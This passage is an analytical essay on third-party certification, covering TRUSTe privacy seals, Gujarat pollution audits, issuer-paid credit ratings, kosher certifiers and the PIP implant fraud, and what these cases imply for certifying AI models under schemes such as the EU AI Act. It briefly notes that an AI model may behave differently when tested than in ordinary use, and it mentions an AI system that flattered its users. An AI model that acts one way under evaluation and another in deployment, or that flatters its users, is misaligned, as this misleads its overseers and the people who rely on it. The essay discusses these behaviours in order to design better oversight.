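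If visitors had known this, the seal would have been worthless and nobody would have paid for it. Edelman suggests that it survived because some people learn slowly or never learn. They had first seen the seal on respectable sites such as Microsoft's, and later clients benefited from that reputation. Certifiers earn a fee for each certificate they issue and nothing for turning an applicant away, as Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, so TRUSTe had little short-term reason to protect the seal's reputation.

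### TRUSTe's reply and the limits of the study

TRUSTe (2006) responded on its blog to an early version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that all the others had to make changes before they were certified. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy.

That objection has some merit. TRUSTe's rules mostly required a site to tell visitors what it did with their data, and a site could send hundreds of emails a week and still qualify. Edelman argued that users take a seal as a general sign of good conduct, so the failures that matter are the ones users would care about. The study is therefore better evidence of whether the seal was a useful guide for visitors than of whether TRUSTe applied its own rules. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

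TRUSTe also responded about four sites that Edelman had singled out. Two had left the programme, including Maxmoolah, which offered "free" gifts. Signing up there had brought one test address 485 emails in a week. Edelman replied that Maxmoolah had held its certificate for over 13 months. TRUSTe said a third site had never had a certificate and was on the public list by mistake. According to Connolly, TRUSTe eventually claimed more than a dozen such mistakes. These mistakes reflect badly on TRUSTe's records, but they also mean that Edelman may have counted some bad sites as certified when they were not. If twelve of the fifty untrustworthy sites were on the list by mistake, the untrustworthy share would fall from 5.4% to 4.2%. About 28 would have to be mistakes for TRUSTe's sites to do no worse than the rest.

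The evidence that TRUSTe's clients got worse over time is weaker. Using old membership lists, Edelman found no untrustworthy sites among the 28 certified in January 1998, and 3.4% among the 1,554 certified in January 2006. But the study applied recent SiteAdvisor ratings to every year, so a dishonest site from 1999 that had since shut down might not be counted as untrustworthy. That would make the early years look better than they were.

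### What people think a seal means

A seal can mislead people who think its standard covers more than it does, even when every certified product meets that standard. Connolly describes research done in 2000 by the accountants behind WebTrust, another web seal. In that research, 22% of participants wrongly believed that the seal meant customers had absolute protection against fraud, and 59% thought the accountant had approved the company's business practices.

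In 2003 other researchers showed consumers three real seals and a fake, "Web Shield", that they had made from clip art. About 15% recognised the fake, compared with 42% for TRUSTe, 29% for BBBOnLine and 8% for WebTrust. The researchers concluded that any official-looking graphic was equally likely to persuade people. This goes too far, since far more people recognised TRUSTe than the fake. But more people recognised the fake than WebTrust, the accountants' real seal, which is bad news for a new mark.

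Studies disagree on whether AI labels raise trust. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023), based on 12 interviews and a representative survey of 302 people, found that labels increased trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. The labels eased worries about privacy more than worries about how well the system worked. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer et al., 2024), a preregistered online experiment, found that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, except among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood these seals least.

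One possible explanation is a "trust tipping point". *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes the theory that labels help most when a system seems moderately trustworthy and do little for systems that people already trust or firmly distrust. If so, a well-known developer would gain little from a mark, like the famous shop, and developers that buyers are unsure about would gain the most.

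A label's wording can also create impressions that no test supports. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) describes a study in which 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then answered questions about AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change how they judged three specific scenarios. But it made them see the AI as more benevolent and easier to use, although they had learned nothing about its intentions or controls. A certifier that has only measured how often a model's safeguards fail would do better to avoid the word.

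Experience with a product may correct such impressions but harm the mark. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they began, those with a certified system trusted it more (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant. Afterwards, their trust depended mainly on how reliable the system had been, and an unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified. But users can learn this way only from errors they notice, and someone who uses a chatbot every day may never see the rare dangerous failures that a safety evaluation tests for.

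A certifier could add a warning about what its mark does not cover, but warnings may not change much either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people and an AI system that tended to flatter its users. Participants saw either no label or one of three increasingly severe warnings. The mildest, which only disclosed that the system was AI, had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings made people trust the system a little less, by at most 0.18 standard deviations, but had only a limited effect on how much its advice swayed them. A note under a safety mark that the tests did not cover medical advice might likewise lower a patient's opinion of the chatbot without stopping the patient from following its advice.

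## Gujarat's pollution auditors and the credit raters: who pays the inspector

TRUSTe's clients paid for its seal and hardly ever lost it, but that doesn't show whether they would have lost it more often if someone else had paid. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists and the state's pollution regulator tested a similar question in an experiment with factory auditors. For two years, they changed how auditors were assigned and paid at about half of a group of factories, kept the old system at the rest, and checked the auditors' readings against independent ones.

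### Audits that cost less than the tests

The High Court of Gujarat created India's first system of third-party environmental audits in 1996, because government inspections seemed to be failing to enforce pollution limits. Each year, every plant with high pollution potential had to choose and pay a firm to audit it. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

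The court had added safeguards. Audit teams needed scientists and engineers with suitable degrees, and the board had to recertify them every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could also strike off auditors whose reports proved inaccurate.

Rules like these, which an AI certifier might well adopt, did not work in Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write that auditors and plants told them a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors must have skipped some measurements. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable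 to act on and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry then went to court to end the audits, complaining that the regulator did not follow up on them, and lost.

### What the experiment changed

The sample was 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The economists randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one as a control group.

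Plants in the new system could no longer choose their auditor. The economists assigned one at random and paid it from a central fund they had raised for the study. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements and leave a small profit.

Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These back-checks were unannounced and measured the same pollutants at the same spots, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. The rules barred the colleges from auditing plants of this kind, so they could not compete for the auditors' work.

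In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Late that year the colleges also back-checked some control plants, without warning the auditors or telling the regulator what they found.

### Fewer false reports and less pollution

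Auditors often reported false readings at the control plants, which stayed under the old system. Gujarat's limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of control plants met the limit, including 73% with readings between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checks found 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

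Some clean plants lost out too. The back-checks found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, perhaps because it was cheaper to write down a narrow pass than to measure. In the audit reports, a plant that had bought good filters could look much like one that had not. A careless AI evaluator could likewise fail to show that a developer's safeguards were unusually strong.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at plants in the new system than at control plants, so the improvement did not come merely from more honest firms volunteering for it. But false reports continued, with auditors placing 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

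Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of control plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' own research network, describes this as a 28% cut in emissions. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be chance. A few extremely dirty control plants also raise the estimate. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

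The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants did nearly all the cleaning up. They had the most to fear from the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was under one and a half times the limit. Honest reports on AI models would likewise change developers' behaviour only if failure had consequences, such as a certifier refusing to renew the mark after learning of a broken safeguard.

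### Which change did the work?

Auditors became much more honest when someone other than the plant chose them, paid them properly and checked their work. The economists introduced these changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately, so the experiment does not show the effect of payment alone.

Two other comparisons hint at which parts of the reform mattered. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors began to earn a bonus for accuracy. Auditors also reported more accurately at control plants after a back-check at one of them, which suggests that checking matters on its own. Both comparisons are weaker than the main one because neither the bonus nor the timing of the checks was randomly assigned.

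Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the package depend on one another. If the regulator had only raised the fee, auditors could have kept the extra money or passed some back to the plant. With back-checks alone, auditors known for leniency would still have won clients. Randomly assigned auditors would still have skipped measurements if the fee did not cover them. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the whole package at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if the back-checkers began colluding with the auditors.

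Gujarat later adopted random assignment statewide. Since March 2015, according to J-PAL, software has picked each plant's auditor, and neither the plant nor the regulator has a say. Plants pay for their audits again, but at a fixed price.

National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment of auditors, although two other clauses refer to audits that a company itself assigns. The rules bar auditors from having financial or family ties to the firms they audit, but leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not mention conflicts of interest from how auditors are paid.

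### When Standard and Poor's began charging issuers

Credit ratings are a better test of how much it matters who pays. Rating agencies estimate for investors how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970. Its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated the same bonds while being paid by different parties.

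Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bond higher than S&P did. After S&P also began charging them, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. This rise lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

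This isolates the effect of payment better than the Gujarat experiment because S&P did not introduce random assignment, back-checks or bonuses along with the new fees. Moody's is the comparison, since anything that made bonds safer should have raised its ratings as well. In the published version of the study (2012), Jiang and colleagues found that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees, where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, or lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain from a better rating.

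But S&P chose when to switch, and it may have changed other things at the same time. The higher ratings may also have been more accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same switches and found that agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that charged investors. Bonsall's explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency more private information. On this view, S&P's earlier ratings were too pessimistic because it lacked that information.

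Both studies could be right, since an agency can learn more from its paying clients and still favour the ones that pay most. Bonsall's argument may matter even more for AI, because an outsider can learn a lot about a company from its published accounts but has little access to a hosted model unless the developer cooperates. If an AI scheme stops developers from hiring their own evaluators, it needs another way to secure that access.

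Charging the users of a rating does not remove bias either. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want such bonds to carry good ratings because they must hold more capital against poorly rated ones. An AI mark could create the same pressure. For example, if regulators required hospitals to use certified models, a hospital that wanted a cheap model might prefer an evaluator that passed it.

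A later study that Penn State describes concludes that issuer-paid rating agencies act responsibly because they have a reputation to maintain. Investors do not seem to rely on that entirely. Badoer, Demiroglu and James found in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* that investors demanded a higher yield when the rating the issuer had paid for was more favorable than one that investors had paid for. Bond investors can make that comparison because both kinds of agency rate the same bond, whereas the buyer of a certified AI model would usually see only one mark.

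### A simple model of the evaluator's choice

Suppose an evaluator finds that a developer's model fails the standard. It can report the failure or grant a false pass. Let c be the chance that someone catches a false pass, and L what the evaluator would then lose in clients, accreditation and damages. Let V be the value of the developer's future fees, and r the amount by which an honest failure lowers the chance that the developer will hire the evaluator again. Honesty pays if

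cL > rV.

The left side is the expected loss from a false pass, and the right side is the expected loss from an honest failure. In an invented example, the future fees are worth $2 million and an honest failure lowers the chance of getting them by half, so rV is $1 million. An evaluator caught granting a false pass loses $10 million.

| Who picks the evaluator | Chance of being caught (c) | Expected loss from a false pass (cL) | Expected loss from an honest failure (rV) | What pays better |
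|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 5% | $0.5 million | $1 million | A false pass |
| The developer | 20% | $2 million | $1 million | Honesty |
| A random draw | 5% | $0.5 million | $0 | Honesty |
| A random draw | 0% | $0 | $0 | Neither |

When the developer chooses the evaluator, honesty becomes the more profitable option for the evaluator once the chance of being caught exceeds 10%. Under random assignment, the developer has no say in who tests its next model, so r is zero and even a 5% chance is enough. In this model, who chooses the evaluator matters more than whose money pays the fee. That is why Gujarat could go back to charging plants without fully restoring the old incentive. A central pool still helps, because a developer that pays the evaluator directly can delay the payment or hint at a bonus.

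The last row of the table shows why random assignment is not enough. In this model, an evaluator that nobody checks neither gains nor loses from a false pass, but real evaluators can save money by skipping tests. If faking the work saves $200,000, a randomly assigned evaluator will do it unless the chance of being caught is above 2%. A bribe would raise that threshold. A generous fixed fee would lower it, because an evaluator with more income to lose has a larger L.

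Back-checking 20% of passes makes c equal to 20% only if every repeat test of a false pass exposes it and somebody acts on the result. If only half of those tests expose the false pass, c falls to 10% and the evaluator in the example has no reason to prefer honesty. An evaluator that repeatedly grants false passes is more likely to be caught. If it grants five, each with an independent 20% chance of exposure, it has a 67% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.8⁵).

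The model fits S&P's behaviour fairly well, since a bond with higher expected fees has a larger V. It also suggests that frontier AI would be a difficult market, because only a few developers can pay for large evaluations, so a single client could account for much of an evaluator's income.

Random assignment would also be harder to arrange for AI evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and measuring smoke at one textile plant is much like measuring it at another. An AI evaluator may need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to complicated clients for more than a year. Evaluators would then spend less of their time learning new systems, but the two sides would also have more time to become friendly.

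The inequality covers only lax evaluation. An evaluator that sells other services to a large developer might profit from failing that developer's new rival, even if it was assigned to the rival at random. Back-checks can expose this too if the certifier retests some of the models that failed. If it retests only the models that passed, evaluators will learn that wrongly failing a model is safer for them than wrongly passing one.

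### Why people trust kosher certifiers

Food companies choose and pay their kosher certifiers, the same arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat, yet observant Jews still rely on the certifiers' symbols. Lytton (2014) tries to explain why in *Competitive Third-Party Regulation*.

Kosher certifiers were not always reliable. In 1925 New York City's Department of Markets estimated that 40% of the meat sold as kosher in the city was not. Certifiers were often individual rabbis who topped up their small salaries with payments directly from the companies they certified.

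The Orthodox Union (OU), now the largest kosher certifier, set out to replace them. Under Rabbi Alexander Rosenberg, who took charge of its certification service in 1950, companies paid the OU's central office, and its rabbis received the same salary whether or not a product passed. Rosenberg persuaded food companies that certification would win them better shelf space. A marketing manager at Duncan Hines recalled that sales of its cake mix to ordinary customers rose 40% in two months. By 1970 the OU had more than 750 supervisors, up from 40 in 1945.

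The evidence that kosher certification is reliable is encouraging but incomplete. The OU certifies half a million products each year, and its lawyers investigate about 500 cases of questionable use of its symbol and act on about 50. New York State inspected food factories more than 3,700 times between 2005 and 2010 and found four violations of its kosher fraud law. But the first figures come from the OU itself, and Lytton concedes there is no objective measure of kosher standards.

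Lytton credits five features of the market:

- Enough customers want kosher food for companies to gain from certification.
- Certifiers compete on their reputation for reliability.
- They depend on one another. An agency that certifies ice cream relies on whoever certified the vanilla extract, so it has reason to check that agency's work.
- Five of more than 300 agencies control over 80% of the American market, which makes it easier to agree on standards and enforce them.
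- A core of observant customers watches closely. They make up only 8% of the people who buy kosher food because it is kosher, but they report suspicious labels and warn one another.

Certifiers also share a religious mission and know one another socially. Many believe that causing another Jew to eat non-kosher food is a grievous sin.

In the model, these certifiers have a high c and a high L, because customers and rival agencies are likely to notice a false pass and a scandal would damage a valuable brand. The rabbis are also salaried, so they don't lose a fee by rejecting a product, though the OU could still lose the client. Without these conditions, the same method of payment can fail badly. Lytton recalls that a private auditor rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people.

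### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

Demand for an AI mark is uncertain, since well-known developers may gain little from one. The kosher market suggests that a small group of customers can create enough demand if companies badly want to reach them. Hospitals and banks could be that group for AI, especially if they refused to buy uncertified models.

Certifiers will compete on reliability only if buyers can tell a careful certifier from a careless one. Kosher agencies help buyers do this by publishing alerts about their own mistakes. An AI certifier could do the same, but experience with privacy seals suggests that most people would not notice the difference. If buyers reward certifiers only for low prices or speed, competition will lower standards.

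AI certifiers come closer to being interdependent. A certifier of medical chatbots would rely on the certificate of the model inside each one, as the ice cream certifier relies on the vanilla certifier. If the model's certificate proved worthless, the chatbot's might be too. But kosher agencies check one another in both directions, because each certifies both ingredients and finished foods. An AI certifier that certified only models would have little reason to watch the firms certifying chatbots.

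Few organisations have the skill and access to evaluate frontier models, so the market would probably be concentrated. This could help certifiers agree on common tests, but it would leave a rejected start-up with few places to apply. Kosher certification has this problem too. Some critics accuse the OU of being needlessly strict so that it can charge for certifying products that do not need it, while others accuse it of cutting corners.

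People who test AI models for danger may well have a sense of mission, as did UL's early engineers, who took lower pay than they could have earned elsewhere. But a certifier cannot count on that sense of mission to survive rapid growth. Close social ties are also riskier in AI if evaluators and developers hire from the same small circle. A tester may find it hard to fail a former colleague's model, or may hope to work for that colleague later.

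Vigilant customers are what AI certification lacks most. An observant shopper can spot a product labelled dairy-free that lists milk among its ingredients. Outside researchers can similarly catch some of an AI model's failures by getting past its safeguards and publishing the result. But they cannot easily tell whether an evaluator skipped a test for dangerous capabilities, and ordinary users seldom see the rare failures. In fire safety, insurers do much of this watching, because they pay for the fires and investigate the causes. AIUC, which offers a commercial certificate for AI agents, claims that insurance can correct the incentive in AI too. But insurers learn from claims, and a rare catastrophe produces none until it has happened. An AI certifier that lets developers pick their evaluators would therefore need to fund frequent back-checks itself, because neither its customers nor its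 insurers are likely to catch enough false passes.

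## PIP breast implants: a certified manufacturer that deceived its certifier

An honest certifier can still pass a bad product if the manufacturer hides the evidence. From 2002 to 2010, the French firm Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with a cheap, unapproved silicone gel while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland kept renewing PIP's certificates. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*, PIP sold nearly a million defective implants, and there were an estimated 400,000 victims, mostly in Latin America. Thousands of women sued TÜV because PIP had gone bankrupt.

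### The CE mark and the notified body

The CE mark is a manufacturer's declaration that its product meets the EU's legal requirements. Unlike the UL mark or TRUSTe's seal, it is compulsory for the products it covers. Makers of low-risk medical devices can usually make the declaration on their own, but makers of riskier devices need a certificate from a notified body. This is a certifier, usually private, that a member state has authorised and reported to the European Commission. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, just as factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors.

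Patients can learn little from the CE mark. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) stressed in *Haftung der vom Hersteller fehlerhafter Silikonbrustimplantate beauftragten Benannten Stelle gegenüber Patientinnen* (2020) that the mark is not a special seal of quality and that patients could not see TÜV's part in the process. The reinsurer Gen Re adds that people associate the mark with thorough testing, although many products that carry it have not been tested.

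### What TÜV checked

The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) sets out TÜV's three tasks under the EU directive on medical devices, none of which required it to open an implant. TÜV had to audit PIP's quality system, the written procedures and records meant to ensure that every implant matched its design. After the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class in 2003, TÜV also had to examine the design itself. Finally, it had to inspect PIP periodically to check that the firm followed its own system.

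TÜV first approved PIP's quality system in October 1997. PIP submitted the design of its silicone implant on 25 February 2004, and TÜV certified it 19 days later. The design file named a gel made by the American company Nusil. But PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 of these implants, according to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court.

According to the German courts, TÜV visited PIP eight times before December 2008, announcing every visit in advance. The BGH's *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017) lists no visits between December 2001 and November 2003, and PIP began using the cheap gel in October 2002. The directive allowed TÜV to make unannounced visits, run tests and demand any information it needed. TÜV ordered no product tests in those years, and TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) confirms that it never tested the implants.

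### How PIP hid the gel

Before each audit, PIP switched production back to the certified process and showed the auditors only paperwork for the approved silicone, Nusil gel. Its staff hid the unapproved gel only once they knew an audit was coming. They also deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from the company's computer records. However, they did not invent purchases of Nusil gel, so anyone who compared those purchases with the number of implants could have seen that PIP was using something else to fill them.

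The French health products regulator found the gel when it inspected the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010, after the implants had begun to rupture unusually often. TÜV had made its last check in January. Rupture figures alone might not have exposed the fraud much sooner. TÜV told the French courts that PIP's rupture rate was about 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, similar to other makers' rates, and rose only at the end of 2009.

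The health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution. More than half of the 30,000 women in France with the implants had them removed, and 7,500 of those had suffered a problem such as leaking gel, infection or inflammation. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, was sentenced to four years in prison for fraud, including fraud against TÜV.

An AI developer could deceive an evaluator as PIP did, by submitting a more cautious version of its model than the one it sells. Even if the developer is honest, its model may behave differently when tested than in ordinary use.

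### Schmitt and the duty to be alert

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. Two German courts rejected her claim. She appealed again to the BGH, which asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required of a notified body.

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, but that they did have to be alert. Once a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take "all the steps necessary" to establish whether the device could keep its certificate. The Court rejected several parties' argument that the inspection powers were entirely optional, because a notified body could not do its job if it were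 free to ignore such evidence.

The Court also held that notified bodies act to protect patients. But the directive did not settle who should pay when a notified body fails, so the Court left that to national law. Member states may not treat these compensation claims worse than similar domestic ones or make them practically impossible to win.

Schmitt lost when the case returned to Germany. The BGH accepted the lower court's finding that TÜV had no reason for suspicion before December 2008. The implants were in the highest risk class, and a manufacturer could easily swap the silicone without anyone noticing, but the court held that these were only abstract dangers and not enough to give TÜV such a reason. Schmitt had filed a French regulator's report on the affair without explaining its contents to the lower courts, and the BGH refused to consider the points she later drew from it.

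In a second German case, a health insurer claimed €50,287 from TÜV for operations on 26 women. In 2020 the BGH overturned the dismissal of that claim. It held that the rules on notified bodies exist to protect patients, so a negligent notified body can owe them damages. It did not decide whether TÜV had been negligent, and sent the case back.

TÜV Rheinland says that by November 2023 German courts had dismissed claims against it in more than 240 decisions, and no claims were still pending there. It says the courts unanimously found that it had fulfilled its duties. It mentions the BGH's 2017 ruling but not its 2020 one. German law now lets patients sue a careless notified body, but by TÜV Rheinland's account no patient has won against it in Germany.

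### The French courts and the missing gel

French courts eventually reached the opposite result. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013 and ordered it to pay 1,700 women a total of €5.8 million in provisional compensation, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015, leaving the women to repay the money. The Cour de cassation quashed that decision in 2018 and sent the case to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021).

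Meanwhile, in a second group of cases, the court in Aix allowed claims against TÜV by 13,456 women and confirmed provisional payments of €3,000 each for anxiety (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). It turned away 6,205 others because their documents did not show that they had received the model TÜV certified. An AI certifier's public list of certified versions would help users avoid this problem, provided they could also prove which version they had used.

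The Cour de cassation upheld the finding of negligence in May 2023. TÜV's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department during audits from November 2004, and some had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit. TÜV objected that comparing gel purchases with implant output was complicated, because auditors would have had to pick out one gel among many materials, separate one type of implant from PIP's others, and allow for stock and cancelled orders. Those difficulties would excuse missing a small discrepancy, but hardly a year in which PIP made 20,000 implants and bought no gel. TÜV could also have asked Nusil how much gel it had delivered.

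The Cour de cassation sent the question of which losses TÜV must cover to an appeal court in Lyon, because the Aix court had held TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001, a date before the fraud began. In another ruling that day, the Cour de cassation (2023) rejected the Paris court's view that TÜV had no duty to make surprise visits before September 2006. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two further rulings from 2024 on a certifier's liability for failing to make unannounced inspections.

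The French and German courts applied the same European test but reached different results, mostly because the evidence differed. The French judges had a criminal investigation that showed what was in PIP's purchasing records and that TÜV's auditors had access to them. In Schmitt's case, in Germany, it was undisputed that TÜV had not regularly checked business records and had no grounds for suspicion. Under the German result, a certifier that never checks business records will not find the evidence that would oblige it to check them. An AI certifier could avoid this problem by listing records that evaluators must check every time, such as deployment logs and incident reports, whether or not they suspect anything.

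### Should certifiers pay the people who relied on them?

The main argument for liability is that it would give certifiers a stronger incentive not to be too lenient. As the BGH pointed out in 2020, a certifier that is too strict risks a contract claim from the manufacturer. If patients cannot sue, a certifier that is too lenient runs no matching risk. The invented evaluator discussed earlier, with a 5% chance of being caught, expected to lose $0.5 million from a false pass and $1 million from an honest failure. If victims could claim another $15 million, the expected loss from a false pass would rise to $1.25 million, more than the loss from an honest failure.

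Holding a certifier liable also compensates people when the manufacturer cannot. PIP was bankrupt, and its insurance covered only harm in France. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in its *Urteil in der Rechtssache C-581/18* (2020) that women harmed elsewhere could not use the EU's general ban on nationality discrimination to challenge that limit. The BGH, however, thought a manufacturer's insolvency was not by itself enough reason to make somebody else pay.

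There are also serious objections to holding certifiers liable. TÜV's lawyer complained that TÜV was being sued in the French cases in place of PIP, which had committed the fraud and deceived TÜV. The appeal court in Schmitt's case feared that a certifier's liability would be unlimited. Giving all 400,000 estimated victims just the €3,000 provisional payment would cost €1.2 billion. Ireland asked the Court of Justice to limit the effect of its ruling in time if it found notified bodies directly liable to patients.

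A certifier facing bills of that size could stop certifying, or keep only the clients it considered safe, which would shut out other developers. A liable certifier pays most when its client cannot, so it would prefer a rich developer to a start-up that might go bankrupt as PIP did. It might also refuse unfamiliar designs, however well they performed in tests.

The PIP rulings have not had such a drastic effect on TÜV Rheinland, which still certifies medical devices. AI evaluators may be easier to deter, because many are small and insurers have little experience from which to price their risks. Limiting liability to negligence, capping it and requiring insurance would make evaluators less likely to leave. But a low cap would remove most of their incentive to refuse false passes. The invented evaluator, with its 5% chance of being caught, would still gain from a false pass unless its total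 possible loss exceeded $20 million.

The German court's reasoning would apply differently to a voluntary AI mark. The BGH held that TÜV's contract with PIP did not protect patients, partly because they had not relied on TÜV's work when choosing their implants. Hospitals and banks would choose AI models partly because of the mark, so they would have a stronger claim based on reliance. But the BGH also found TÜV potentially liable because legislation gave notified bodies duties towards patients. A private AI certifier would have no such duties unless legislators created them, so it would do better to state in its rules whom it would compensate and for what.

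### What EU law changed afterwards

The European Commission acted before most of these judgments. In 2013 it recommended that notified bodies make surprise visits at least once every three years. The Medical Device Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2017 and has applied since May 2021, made these visits compulsory but set a lower minimum of one every five years. Notified bodies must also carry out a regular audit at least every 12 months and test samples of the devices as part of their surprise visits.

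For the riskiest devices, the regulation requires the notified body, where appropriate, to compare the quantity of materials a manufacturer bought or made with the quantity of finished devices. This new check might have exposed PIP in 2004. The regulation also bars the same person from leading audits of one manufacturer for more than three years in a row, and it requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover to meet potential claims.

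Governments now also supervise notified bodies more closely. Experts from the Commission and other member states join the national authority in assessing each applicant, which makes it harder for one lenient country to authorise weak certifiers. The French medical journal Prescrire expected that the stronger powers would take several years to have an effect.

Under the new rules, every notified body had to apply again, and there were soon too few of them to recertify all the devices on the market. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device, to move older products to the new rules. The tougher rules for notified bodies contributed more to this shortage than fear of lawsuits did. An AI scheme that suddenly raised its standards for evaluators could also quickly run short of them, leaving safe models waiting for a mark.

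An AI certifier could make a similar comparison of materials with output by asking a developer's cloud provider how much computing power the developer had bought, then checking that amount against the training runs the developer had declared. The match would be looser than between gel and implants, because developers also use computing power for research and to serve customers. But a large unexplained amount could point to undeclared training. The cloud provider's invoices would be better evidence than the developer's summary of them, just as Nusil's delivery figures would have been harder for PIP to manipulate than the files in its own factory.

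### The AI Act's CE mark

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the same structure for high-risk AI systems. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must carry out a conformity assessment and attach a CE mark, which may be digital. By attaching the mark, the provider declares that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

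Although the Act's rules resemble those for medical devices, most providers of systems for uses such as hiring or credit scoring assess themselves, without a notified body. The table includes the dates that have applied since the EU amended the Act in 2026. The original dates for high-risk systems were August 2026 and August 2027.

| Type of AI | Who assesses it | CE mark | Main obligations apply from |
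|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk biometric systems | The provider, if it fully applies recognised standards; otherwise a notified body or, for some public uses, an authority | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products such as lifts | A notified body, where the product's own law requires one | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
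| General-purpose models | The provider, under the Commission's supervision | No | 2 August 2025 |

When a notified body assesses a biometric system under the AI Act, it examines the provider's quality system and technical documentation, much as TÜV did at PIP. It can also run its own tests, and can inspect the trained model if other ways of checking are insufficient. It must audit the provider periodically, but the Act does not require surprise visits. In that respect the Act is closer to the old device directive than to the device rules adopted after PIP.

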